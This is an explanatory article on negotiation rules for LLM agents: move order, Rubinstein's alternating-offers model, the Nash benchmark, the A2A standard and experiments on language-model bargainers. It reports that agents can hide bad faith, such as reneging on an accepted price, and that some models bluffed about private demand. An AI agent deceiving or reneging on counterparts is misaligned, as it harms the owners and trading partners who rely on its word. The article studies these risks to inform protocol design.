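# Designing the rules of negotiation between AI agents: move order, simultaneity, turns and replanning

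## What a negotiation protocol is and what it should achieve

A negotiation protocol is the set of rules under which parties bargain. It specifies which moves each party may make, when they may make them, and what ends the negotiation. People mostly leave these rules to custom and sort out misunderstandings as they arise. Programs that bargain for different owners need the rules in advance, including whether a given message counts as an offer and whether a "yes" binds the sender. These rules now matter in practice because of LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions on behalf of a person or firm. In Project Deal, a test market, such agents bought and sold goods for human owners.

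In a simple negotiation, a seller will take no less than 40 for a used bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than 100. Each figure is a reservation price, the worst price that party would accept. At a price p, the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − p, so their gains add up to 60 whatever the price. This total is called the surplus. If talks fail, the seller keeps the bicycle, the buyer keeps the money, and neither gains anything. Economists call this the disagreement outcome.

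Reservation prices depend on the other deals available. If a second buyer is willing to pay 55, the seller has no reason to accept less than 55 from the first, and the surplus from a deal with the first buyer shrinks to 45.

Each side knows only its own reservation price, 40 for the seller and 100 for the buyer, so each has a reason to bluff. If the seller insists on 80 and the buyer claims that 60 is the limit, they may both walk away from a sale that would have left them better off by a combined 60.

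### Protocol and strategy

*Automated Negotiation* (Jennings et al., 2001) defines a protocol as the rules covering who may take part, the states a negotiation can be in, the events that move it from one state to another, and the valid actions in each state, meaning who may send which message to whom. For the bicycle, a complete protocol might run as follows. The seller's agent names a price. The buyer's agent may accept it, name another price or leave. If the buyer's agent names another price, the seller's agent has the same three options. The talks end when someone accepts or leaves, or after ten offers. This is a version of alternating offers, the most familiar protocol in the field.

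Protocols also differ in how much of a deal the parties may change. In the simplest kind that Jennings and colleagues describe, the other side can only accept or reject the terms. A looser protocol lets the parties change the values, as when the buyer answers a price of 90 with an offer of 60. The loosest lets them add or remove issues during the talks. Jennings and colleagues give the example of a car salesman who offers a year's free insurance to clinch the sale.

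None of these rules determines whether the seller opens at 95 or at 75. That is strategy: how an agent chooses among the moves that the protocol allows. A classic family of strategies, which Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings published in 1998, ties each offer to the time left. Suppose the buyer's agent starts at 20 and is willing to reach 100 by a deadline T. At time t it can offer

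20 + 80 · (t/T)^k

where k sets how long it holds out. Halfway to the deadline, an agent with k = 1 offers 60. With k = 2 it offers only 40, and with k = ½ it has already reached about 77. All three agents obey the same protocol and will probably pay different prices.

The distinction matters because a designer controls the protocol but seldom controls the strategies of other people's agents. A theorem about a protocol usually describes what happens when everyone plays well, and real agents may not. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a sealed-bid auction whose rules make it best for every bidder to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. Over 30 trials per model, one language model did so every time. The other bid close to its true value but matched it exactly in only 3.3% of trials. With either model, the item went to the bidder who valued it most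 in every trial, so the second model's inexact bids did not reduce efficiency in this auction. They still show that a designer has to test whether the agents that will use the protocol respond to its incentive to be truthful.

### From rule-based agents to language models

Research on bargaining programs began in the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted programs on separate machines to divide up work. In Reid Smith's contract net of 1980, one program announced a task and others bid for it. The standard of good play came from economics, chiefly from John Nash's account of a reasonable bargain (1950) and Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers (1982). In the 1990s, as Albayaydh and Zhao recount, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin classified the situations in which agents negotiate, Sarit Kraus and colleagues added time pressure, and a later competition pitted hand-written agents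 against one another. Most of these agents exchanged offers in a fixed format. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual one, in which an agent can only accept the last proposal, make a counter-proposal or end the talks. Such agents were easy to analyse, but their owners had to state their preferences as numbers, which non-specialists found hard. Opponents could also exploit an agent whose behaviour they could predict, which is still a problem.

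Agents built on language models don't need a fixed format. An owner can write "sell my bike, try for 80, don't go under 40", and the agent can bargain in ordinary sentences. This freedom brings back the ambiguity that formal agent languages had tried to keep out, as Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology*. "I could probably do 70 if you throw in the lock" might be an offer or just a way to gauge interest. From 2023, researchers built test games for such agents, including NegotiationArena, and in several of them models accepted offers that were plainly worse than others open to them. Those models are several generations old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. Albayaydh and Zhao also suggest that agents may concede too soon because training on human approval rewards agreeableness, a possible cause that better reasoning would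 not automatically remove.

### What Agent2Agent does and does not specify

Agents built by different companies also need a common way to reach one another. The main open standard for this is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation, a host of open-source projects, that June. The first stable version came out in March 2026. In August the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting an agent to its tools and data. According to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), by November the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

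A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the standard, that the Google, Amazon and Microsoft clouds support it natively, and that it is in live use in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms. Conformity lags behind these endorsements. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, from APIs.io, a directory of programming interfaces, found 421 providers that publish an A2A description of their agent and graded 258 of them, about three in five, as conforming to version 1.0.0.

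A2A standardises four objects, which *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes for programmers. An Agent Card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A Message carries text, files or structured data. A Task is a unit of work with an identity and a state, and an Artifact is what the task produces. A task can be submitted, working, waiting for input, waiting for credentials, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and the ninth state is a technical placeholder. None of these states means that an offer is pending or that the other side has accepted it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses "negotiate" to mean agreeing on a format, such as text or files.

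Two agents could thus haggle over the bicycle through A2A in valid messages, and no rule in the standard would stop the seller's agent from answering an acceptance at 70 with a demand for 80. The standard also doesn't define whether 70 is a fairer price than 99. The agents are opaque to each other, so the buyer's side sees the messages and task states that the seller's side returns, but not the seller's model, memory or plan. This lets agents keep their reservation prices private, but it also lets them hide bad faith.

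A transport standard can still shape the bargaining by default. In A2A, one agent acts as the client and sends the first message. Unless the programmer changes a setting, the client's call then waits until the other agent finishes the task or asks for more input. A negotiation over plain A2A will therefore tend to proceed in turns, with the client moving first, even though nobody chose that order for its effect on the price.

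Designers can add bargaining rules on top of A2A. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent can declare support for extra functions on its Agent Card, and Albayaydh and Zhao propose software that checks each message against the negotiation's rules before delivery. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026) describes a full example built by an industry working group, in which a simulated retailer's agent bought 100 tents from competing suppliers. A2A carried the messages, and a separate draft standard called A2CN supplied the moves: offer, counter, accept and walk away.

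The group found that even this was not enough. The buyer bargained with three suppliers at once, so it also needed a rule to accept no offer until every supplier had given a final answer. The rule let the buyer compare $91.68 from one supplier with $92.24 from another and take the cheaper. Otherwise, the order would have gone to whichever supplier replied first, whatever its price, and every log entry would have looked normal.

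### A benchmark for the price

To judge a protocol, a designer needs some idea of a reasonable bargain. The usual benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution: the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement outcomes. For the bicycle, that means choosing p to maximise

(p − 40) × (100 − p).

The product is largest where its derivative, 140 − 2p, equals zero, which gives p = 70. Each side then gains 30 and the product is 900. At a price of 60 the gains are 20 and 40, and the product falls to 800.

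Nash listed four conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that the only rule meeting them all is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The rule must not choose a deal if both parties would prefer another available one. It must treat parties in identical positions identically. The chosen deal must stay the same if a party's gains are measured on a different scale. It must also stay the same if options that were not chosen are removed.

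The last condition is the most disputed. Suppose the marketplace caps the price of second-hand bicycles at 80. The Nash solution stays at 70, because the cap only removes prices that were not chosen anyway. A rival rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each party a gain in proportion to the largest gain it could get. Without the cap, this rule also gives a price of 70. With the cap, the seller can gain at most 40 and the buyer at most 60, so their gains become 24 and 36 and the price drops to 64.

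The benchmark also changes with the parties' alternatives. If the seller has another buyer at 60, the Nash price for this sale is 80, halfway between 60 and 100, so an agent that sells for 80 has not exploited anyone by this standard.

If a protocol applied the benchmark directly, by asking both agents for their reservation prices and setting the price halfway between, the agents could lie. A seller whose true reservation price is 40 could report 60 and get 80, instead of 70, from a buyer who honestly reports 100. If the seller reports 75 and the buyer reports 65, no price suits both reports and the sale is lost. The benchmark is most useful for testing a protocol before the market opens, because the researcher in an experiment assigns the reservation prices and can compare each result with 70, while nobody in a live market sees both numbers.

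### Measuring exploitation, cooperation and stability

A designer wants a protocol under which neither side can exploit the other, the parties cooperate well enough to find the available gains, and the result holds. The designer also needs a way to measure how well a protocol meets each aim.

Exploitation means that one party gains at another's expense through its position in the protocol or through the other's predictable mistakes. To measure the effect of position, a tester swaps the seats and keeps everything else the same. If the seller's agent averages 76 when it makes the first offer and 68 when it makes the second, moving first is worth 8 to the seller. To detect predictable mistakes, the tester replaces an ordinary opponent with one built to find weaknesses and records how far the agent's gain falls. The tester should also record the opponent's gain, because a loss is exploitation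 only if the opponent benefits from it. If a seller pushes the price from 70 to 90, the buyer loses 20 and the seller gains 20, which is exploitation. If the talks collapse and both sides lose 30, it is not.

Vente and colleagues describe a broader version of the hostile-opponent test. Researchers simulate many negotiations and let agents switch to whatever strategy did well in the last round, so agents eventually stop using strategies that others can exploit.

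These tests need repeated runs. The MACH Alliance's tent-buying agent had a private ceiling of $94 a unit. In an early version with no competitive rival supplier, it paid $91.88 on average and the full ceiling in 3 of 20 runs. Every deal was valid and within the agent's authority, so any single run would have looked like a success. In a later version, where suppliers had no reason to walk away, five identical runs all settled at the supplier's lowest acceptable price. The advantage moved from the supplier to the buyer because the alternatives had changed. A tester measuring the effect of a seat therefore has to hold each party's alternatives fixed.

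The measure of cooperation is the share of the possible surplus that the parties realise. Albayaydh and Zhao use a similar measure, the efficiency ratio, which divides the total value the parties achieve by the highest total they could have achieved. For the bicycle, it is safer to count gains over the disagreement outcome. With raw values, a failed sale would still score 40%, because the seller keeps a bicycle worth 40 and the highest possible total is 100.

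In a sale over price alone, every agreement realises the whole surplus unless delay reduces its value. A discount factor is the fraction of a gain's value that remains after one round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a deal three rounds late keeps 0.9³ of its value, or about 73%. When there is a second issue, such as delivery, the parties can also lose surplus by agreeing on the wrong terms. If a sale without delivery creates a surplus of 60, and delivery is worth 15 to the buyer and costs the seller 5, the best deal includes delivery and creates a surplus of 70.

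| Outcome of the bicycle sale | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Share of surplus | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 70, at once | 30 | 30 | 100% | 900 |
| Price 99, at once | 59 | 1 | 100% | 59 |
| Price 70, after three rounds of delay | 21.9 | 21.9 | 73% | 478 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Testing a protocol's stability requires three measures. The first is the number of deadlocks, which are negotiations that end without a deal although a surplus existed. The second is the number of broken deals, which are agreements that a party later abandons. The third is the most an agent could gain by departing from the expected play or from the agreement while the others keep to it. For example, if a seller has agreed to a price of 70 and a stranger then offers 85, the seller would gain 15 by breaking the deal, so the agreement's stability depends on a penalty or other loss that outweighs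 that gain.

Deadlock is the easiest of these to count, but small samples can make it look more informative than it is. In Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining trials, free conversation ended in agreement about 97% of the time with one model and 93.3% with the other, while a structured protocol raised both to 100%. Each condition had 30 trials, so the difference is one failed negotiation for the first model and two for the second.

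The aims can conflict. Suppose the protocol allows the seller a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the seller has guessed the buyer's limit and asks for 99. A buyer who cares only about money accepts, since a gain of 1 is better than nothing. The sale realises the full surplus of 60 without delay, and neither party could have done better by a different move, so the protocol fully achieves cooperation and stability. Yet the seller takes 59 of the 60. If the buyer had held the right to make the only offer, a price of 41 would have reversed the shares, so that right is worth 58 to either party.

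A designer could remove that advantage by fixing the price of every bicycle at 70 and letting each side say only yes or no. Neither agent could then gain from its position in the negotiation or from bluffing. But a buyer willing to pay at most 65 would have to refuse, even if the seller would have accepted 50. The rule protects agents from exploitation but prevents some trades that would benefit both sides. The size of that loss depends on how much buyers and sellers differ from one another.

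For agents that bargain over more than one fixed price, the design choices come in roughly this order:

1. Who makes the first offer, and whether that position carries an advantage.
2. Whether the agents take turns at all, or choose their moves without sight of each other's.
3. What a turn may contain, such as a price alone or a price with free text, and when the talks end.
4. Whether an agent may bind itself to a position, or revise one, before there is a deal.
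5. What an agent owes if it abandons a deal it has made.
6. How turns pass among three or more parties.
7. What further rules a marketplace needs when many buyers and sellers meet at once.
8. How the operator enforces the rules and tests them before real money depends on them.

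## Choosing who makes the first offer

Under alternating offers, one agent has to open. If the designer doesn't choose which one, a default will decide, as in A2A, where the client sends the first message. The opener may get a better price simply by moving first, which economists call a first-mover advantage. Bargaining theory gives the exact size of this advantage when both sides know each other's reservation prices, and it is small for patient agents. Without that knowledge, the opener can lose more than it gains by going first, because the other side can learn something about it from its offer.

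### Rubinstein's model

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two agents alternate offers with no limit on the number of rounds. They settle because a delayed agreement is worth less to them, as measured by their discount factors, δ₁ and δ₂. An agent that refuses an offer has to wait a round before it can make its own. The agent that makes the first offer has an advantage because the other would rather avoid that wait.

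Take the surplus as 1. Let x be the share that agent 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that agent 2 keeps when it proposes. With no last round, an agent faces the same situation every time its turn comes, so x and y can stay constant. Agent 1 should offer agent 2 exactly what agent 2 could get by refusing, which is y one round later:

1 − x = δ₂ · y

If agent 1 offered less, agent 2 would refuse. If it offered more, it would give money away. Agent 2 reasons the same way about its own offers:

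1 − y = δ₁ · x

So y = 1 − δ₁x. Substituting this into agent 1's condition gives 1 − x = δ₂ − δ₁δ₂x, and therefore

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

This shows only that a stable division exists. Rubinstein proved that it is the only one, provided neither agent believes a threat that the other would not want to carry out. A short version of the proof starts with M, the largest share that agent 1 could get as opener in any such outcome. When agent 2 proposes, agent 1 will accept any offer worth more than δ₁M, so agent 2 can get at least 1 − δ₁M. Agent 2 will therefore refuse any opening offer worth less than δ₂(1 − δ₁M), so M is at most 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁M). Rearranging gives M ≤ x. The same steps show that agent 1's smallest share as opener is at least x, so the largest and smallest shares both equal x.

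For the bicycle, suppose both agents have a discount factor of 0.9. The opener's share is 0.1/0.19, or 52.6% of the surplus of 60. If the seller opens, it asks for about 71.6, which leaves the buyer 28.4. The buyer accepts at once, because refusing and making the next offer would give it 31.6 a round later, which is worth only 0.9 × 31.6 = 28.4 now. If the buyer opens, the price is about 68.4, so opening is worth about 3.2 to either agent.

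If the buyer is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, the price rises to about 82.9 when the seller opens and 78.6 when the buyer does. Making the buyer less patient moves the price by 10 or 11, while changing who opens moves it by 3 or 4, so an owner would do better to look for a patient agent than to try to secure the first offer.

The value of the opening has its own formula. As responder, agent 1 gets δ₁x, so opening instead is worth x − δ₁x, or

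(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

of the surplus. Swapping the two discount factors leaves this unchanged, so both agents value the opening equally, however different their patience. If a single round of delay would destroy the whole gain for both of them, the formula gives 1 and the opener takes everything, as in a take-it-or-leave-it offer. As both factors approach 1, the value falls to zero.

Shorter rounds bring the factors closer to 1. If an agent keeps 90% of its gain over a minute and the operator fits ten rounds into that minute, the agent keeps about 99% over each round. The table shows the effect on the price.

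| Discount factors (seller, buyer) | Seller opens | Buyer opens | Value of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 71.58 | 68.42 | 3.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.9, rounds ten times shorter | 70.16 | 69.84 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 82.86 | 78.57 | 4.29 |
| 0.9 and 0.8, rounds ten times shorter | 80.97 | 80.54 | 0.43 |

When rounds are very short, making the first offer gives almost no advantage, but the more patient seller still gets nearly 81. Shorter rounds reduce how much both sides lose from each refusal without changing which side loses less by waiting.

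The result depends on strong assumptions. Both agents know both reservation prices and discount factors. Neither makes mistakes, and each relies on the other not to. There is no fixed last round, since having one would shift power towards whoever makes the final offer. Under these conditions the agents never haggle, because the opener can work out the least favourable offer the other side will accept.

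Language-model agents do haggle, but some of their prices fit the bargaining model's general pattern. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model now several generations old, bargained over one item, with the seller always making the first offer. When both agents knew both values and were told to close the deal quickly, the price settled above the midpoint by 28% of the surplus. When they were told to be patient, the gap fell to 13%. In the bicycle example, those prices would be about 87 and 78. Once the surplus was large, the gap stayed at a roughly constant share of it, as the formula predicts.

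The experiment is only a loose test. The researchers didn't give the agents discount factors but fitted them to the prices afterwards, getting 0.28 for the hurried agents and 0.59 for the patient ones. A factor of 0.28 means that one round of delay destroys almost three quarters of the gain, and it is hard to believe that any agent's real preferences are that extreme. The buyer also never made the first offer, so the seller's advantage could have come from being the seller as easily as from moving first.

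### What an opening offer reveals

Deng and colleagues also ran a version in which the buyer knew both values and the seller knew only its own cost, again with both agents in a hurry. The seller lost its advantage, and the price averaged almost exactly the midpoint. A seller that opens without knowing the buyer's limit has to guess the highest price the buyer will accept, and it may guess too low or too high.

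An agent that makes the first offer also risks revealing private information. Suppose the seller of the bicycle thinks the buyer's limit is either 60 or 100. If both sides knew the limit and the buyer opened, the price would be about 49 for a limit of 60 and about 68 for a limit of 100. A buyer whose limit is 100 therefore wants the seller to believe it is 60. If it opens at 65, the seller can tell that its limit is 100, because a buyer with a limit of 60 would not offer that much. Revealing its limit could cost the buyer 19, about six times what making the first offer is worth in Rubinstein's model.

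A buyer whose limit really is 60, by contrast, wants the seller to know it, and making the first offer gives it an early chance to say so. Moving first can therefore help one buyer and hurt another.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found signs of both effects. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained against a copy of itself over a supply contract. The seller made goods for $30 a unit and the buyer resold them for $60. They had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high, around 80 units, or low, around 40. The buyer made the first offer in 1,080 negotiations and the seller in another 1,080, with the same mix of models, demand and patience in each set.

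When buyers opened, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand for 41.6, so the first message nearly gave away the buyer's private demand level. High-demand buyers then paid an average of $42.89 a unit and low-demand buyers $40.32, a gap too large to attribute to chance. When sellers opened, the averages were $41.80 and $42.27, with no clear gap. High-demand buyers therefore paid more when they opened and low-demand buyers paid less, but these differences were small compared with the standard deviation of about $9 within each group.

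A high-demand buyer could have bluffed by asking for 40 units, but most didn't. Another language model classified the buyers' messages and private reasoning, and it labeled high-demand buyers as posing as low-demand ones in about 14% of their turns. Bluffing in this game carries a risk that it wouldn't in the bicycle sale, since a buyer that pretends to need 40 units may end up with only 40.

Speaking first is also a disadvantage in some negotiations that don't involve money. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that schedule meetings for people with private calendars. Five agents each manage a 16-slot calendar and must schedule five meetings one after another, each attended by three of the agents. The study measures lost privacy in calendar slots by asking every agent after each meeting how its beliefs about the others' calendars have changed, and counting only changes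 towards the truth.

In Zou and colleagues' scheduling tasks, agents that spoke first lost 4.71 slots' worth of privacy per meeting, after an allowance for what scheduling requires, while agents that spoke later lost 3.78. First speakers lost more with all seven models, and the difference was statistically clear for six. The first speaker has to suggest times, or rule them out, before it has seen how much the others will disclose. Speaking first did not spare agents disruption to their calendars, which was about the same for first and later speakers (1.84 and 1.86). Because the tasks balanced who spoke first, the order of speaking is a good explanation for the difference in privacy loss. However, the privacy figures rely on the agents' own reports of what they had learned. The agents were also cooperating, whereas in a sale the other side would have a reason to use what it learned.

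### Whether opening changes the price

The supply-contract experiment is also the best available test of how much opening is worth overall, because it balanced who opened and told both agents both discount factors. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when they didn't, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. If both sides had known the demand, Rubinstein's formula would give an average advantage of about 8 points across the experiment's four pairs of discount factors. Liang and Xu's equilibrium benchmark, which allows for the hidden demand, gives about 4 points.

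Individual shares varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 36 points, so a gap of 1.3 points can't be distinguished from zero. It can't quite be distinguished from 4 either, but it is well below 8. The talks took about three rounds in either order.

Patience mattered far more than who opened, as the theory predicts. The buyer's share was 71% when the buyer had a discount factor of 0.9 and the seller 0.4, and 40% when these were reversed. The benchmark predicts about 91% and 13%, so the agents responded to patience in the right direction but stayed too close to an even split. The experiment's design explained only 15% of the variation in shares. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, and the order of opening for 0% after rounding. Much of the other 85% came from chance and from which company's model was bargaining, which the calculation left out.

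Results from other experiments look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) introduced AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets. In one of them, the buyer's agent bargains for a camera. The researchers either set the seller's opening price at $550 or $520, or let the buyer open. The average prices were as follows.

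| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 444.6 | 432.1 | 422.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 470.2 | 455.4 | 434.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 481.4 | 476.0 | 485.6 |

Compared with the $520 condition, two of the three buyers did better when they opened, by about $10 and $21, and the third did about $10 worse. Oh and colleagues interpret this as a possible first-mover advantage for buyers, but results from three old models that don't all point in the same direction are weak evidence for one. The table also omits deal rates, and a buyer that opens aggressively can lower its average price by failing to close the more expensive deals.

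In the older NegotiationArena games, the effect of moving first is hard to separate from the effects of a player's role and starting resources. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, ran the games with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude. In a game about splitting $100, the opener ended with more money than the other player in at least 77% of the games that had a winner, whichever models played, but the opener also held the $100 at the start. In a sale where the seller valued the item at 40 and the buyer at 60, the seller always opened, yet most pairs of models settled below the midpoint of 50, which favored the buyer. GPT-4 as buyer paid about 41 on average. Because the buyer never opened, the results can't show whether buying was the easier role or replying was an advantage.

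A third game, in which the players swapped two kinds of resource, separates the two better because the players started in mirrored positions, each with 25 units of one resource and 5 of the other. The second player usually won. In decisive games between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, GPT-4 won 76% when it went second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it went second. This may be partly due to plain error, since GPT-4 often proposed trades such as 10 units of one resource for 3 of the other, even though the goal was to maximise total resources. An agent that makes such offers does better when the other side goes first.

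### Strategic advantage or anchoring error

A first offer can also influence the price by acting as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards it even if it carries no information. In AgoraBench, cutting the seller's opening price for a camera by $30, while changing nothing else about the camera, lowered the final price by $5 to $15. In the NegotiationArena sale, Bianchi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.716 between GPT-4's opening price and the final price over 100 games.

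Correlations like this can mislead. In those 100 games the seller's cost varied between 20 and 40, and a seller with a high cost will tend to open high and settle high even if its opening has no effect on the buyer. In the supply-contract experiment, the correlation between the first quantity and the final one was 0.911 when buyers opened and only 0.164 when sellers opened. This is weak evidence that buyers anchor more strongly, because most of the difference disappears when high-demand and low-demand buyers are analyzed separately. Among high-demand buyers the correlation was 0.349 when buyers opened and 0.435 when sellers opened, and among low-demand buyers it was 0.310 and 0.269. When buyers opened, those with high demand started near 78 and finished near 74, while those with low demand started and finished near 42, so combining the two groups produces a high correlation even if the opening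 had little effect. Liang and Xu also attribute the high figure to buyers revealing their demand.

Even evidence of a real anchoring effect isn't evidence of a first-mover advantage. Bianchi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 agents tended to propose a price close to the average of the last two offers. Suppose two agents did exactly that with the bicycle. If the seller opens at 95 and the buyer counters with 45, the next offers are 70, 57.5 and 63.75, and they converge on about 61.7. If the buyer opens at 45 and the seller counters with 95, the offers converge on about 78.3. In general, the final price is one third of the opening plus two thirds of the reply. A higher opening does raise the price, which is anchoring, but the seller still gets almost 17 more by going second. This calculation assumes that the reply doesn't depend on the opening, which may not be true of real agents.

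Designers need to distinguish strategy from error because the remedies differ. A strategic advantage comes from the rules and would remain with perfect agents, whereas an anchoring error comes from the agent and might be removed by a better model or prompt. GPT-4 made errors of this kind. When Bianchi and colleagues gave the buyer a valuation about ten times the seller's cost, the GPT-4 buyer answered the seller's opening price with a higher one in 41% of games, which no theory of bargaining recommends. Oh and colleagues describe a buyer running on GPT-4o mini that abandoned its own anchor, offering $480, dropping to $475 and $450, and then returning to $480.

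Two experiments would separate the explanations. The first makes the opening number meaningless. The experimenter tells both agents that the limits are 40 and 100 and that both discount factors are 0.9, then picks the seller's opening at random from 80, 90 and 120 and tells the buyer that it was random. A strategic buyer refuses all three, since each is above 71.6, and then offers 68.4. If the final price rises with the random number, the buyer is anchoring. The AgoraBench comparison is similar in that the researchers chose the opening price, but the buyer didn't know the seller's cost and could reasonably infer a lower cost from a lower asking price.

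The other experiment is to swap which agent makes the first offer, at several levels of patience. Under Rubinstein's formula, opening the bicycle negotiation should be worth 3.2 when both discount factors are 0.9 and 15 when both are 0.6. An anchoring effect would not be expected to vary with patience in this way. Deng and colleagues found a smaller first-offer advantage with more patient agents, which favours the strategic explanation. However, they never swapped which agent opened, and their prompt for impatience also told agents to accept a slightly worse price. Liang and Xu did make the swap and found almost no advantage. On present evidence, a designer has more reason to worry about what a first offer reveals than about the price advantage it gives.

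### Ways to neutralise the opening

In Rubinstein's model, shortening the rounds reduces the first mover's advantage, but this affects only the strategic part of the advantage, not anchoring or leaked information. It may not even affect the strategic part, because an agent's patience can come from its prompt. Liang and Xu distinguish what the owner actually loses by waiting from the discount factor that the owner tells the agent to use. Agents exchange offers in seconds, so the owner usually loses almost nothing by waiting another round. But if the prompt specifies a 10% loss per round, the agent will act on that figure, and cutting the round from a minute to a second will change nothing. Talks may also take more rounds when the agents see no loss from delay. When the researchers removed discounting from the prompts, the talks lengthened from 3.4 rounds to 4.0.

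Rotation suits parties that deal with each other repeatedly, such as a shop and its supplier, but not strangers who meet once to trade a bicycle. Each party opens every other negotiation, so the advantages cancel out if the deals are of similar size. With both discount factors at 0.9, opening is worth 5.3% of the surplus, which is 3.16 on the bicycle and 316 on a deal with a surplus of 6,000. An agent that knows the schedule could therefore hold back its large deals until its turn to open.

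Letting the weaker side open does little to correct the imbalance, and it requires the designer to know which side is weaker. When the buyer has a discount factor of 0.8 and the seller 0.9, the price is 12.9 above the midpoint of 70 if the seller opens and 8.6 above if the buyer does, so switching the opener removes only a third of the gap. If the operator asks the agents how patient they are, each has a reason to claim to be in a hurry. A side that is weak for some other reason may also be worse off opening. A buyer who needs the bicycle today and would pay 100 for it is impatient but also has the most to hide, and a less capable model may open with a blunder. A side whose position is already public, such as a seller with a posted list price, has less to lose by opening, though its price will still act as an anchor.

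A coin toss requires no judgement about either side. If both sides are equally patient, it makes the expected price of the bicycle exactly 70, although each sale is still at 71.6 or 68.4. It does not remove any advantage one side has from being more patient. Both parties have to trust the toss. The operator can make the draw, or each agent can send a sealed 0 or 1, and the buyer makes the first offer if the two numbers match. With sealed numbers, a party that refuses to reveal its number should lose the toss, because otherwise it could back out whenever it saw that it had lost.

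The operator can also use the toss to learn whether it matters who opens in its own market. Because the toss spreads high and low reservation prices evenly across the two move orders, the operator can compare average prices and the share of talks that end in a deal without knowing anyone's limit. If the prices of similar bicycles have a standard deviation of 10, about 160 sales in each order would usually be enough to detect a difference of 3.2 in average price.

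## Choosing simultaneous moves instead of turns

A coin toss makes the opening fair on average, but one agent still moves first in every sale. A designer can instead have both agents choose without seeing each other's move. Game theorists call such moves simultaneous even if one message reaches the server before the other, because the term depends on what each agent knows when it chooses. Hiding the moves removes any advantage of going first. It also stops an agent from adapting to the other's move, even though adapting would sometimes help both.

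### Three games, with and without an order

Three small games show when move order matters. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 come from an experiment on language models in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026). The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can deliver what it promised or cheat.

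| Prisoner's dilemma | Agent 2 delivers | Agent 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 delivers | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

With simultaneous moves, each agent gets more by cheating whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other delivers, 1 instead of 0 if it cheats), so both cheat and get 1. The result is the same if agent 1 moves first. Agent 2 cheats whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 would get 0 by delivering and cheats too. Changing the move order therefore doesn't produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that the agents play only once. Cooperation requires repeated dealings, penalties or something else that makes cheating less rewarding.

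In a stag hunt, both agents do best by acting together, but doing so is risky. For example, two shops' agents might each choose between placing a joint bulk order and buying alone from a supplier with little stock.

| Stag hunt | Agent 2 joins | Agent 2 buys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 joins | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 buys alone | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With simultaneous moves, the only stable outcomes without randomising are that both agents join or both buy alone. If agent 1 thinks the other will join with probability q, joining is worth 5q and buying alone is worth 3q + (1 − q), so it should join only if q is above 1/3. Two wary agents can therefore both buy alone and get only 1 each. If they take turns, agent 1 can safely join first, because agent 2 will see this and join too, getting 5 instead of 3. Both get 5, and neither gains from being first.

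In chicken, each agent can hold out for the better terms or yield.

| Chicken | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Agent 1 holds out | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here it is stable for one agent to hold out and the other to yield, but simultaneous moves don't determine which agent yields. If the agents can't tell their roles apart, it is stable for each to yield with probability 1/3. Both then hold out in 4/9 of cases, and each expects a payoff of 1.67. With turns, the first mover holds out and the second yields, because yielding gives it 1 and holding out gives it 0. The order prevents both from holding out, but the first mover gains more than the two agents gain in total, because the second gets 1 instead of the 1.67 it could expect with simultaneous moves.

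When agents mainly need to match each other, as in choosing a delivery date or a data format, a designer should have one agent move first and let the others see its move. Haggling over a price is closer to the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield, so the designer has to weigh the risk that simultaneous moves end without a deal against the advantage that turns give the first mover.

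### Simultaneous demands on a surplus of 60

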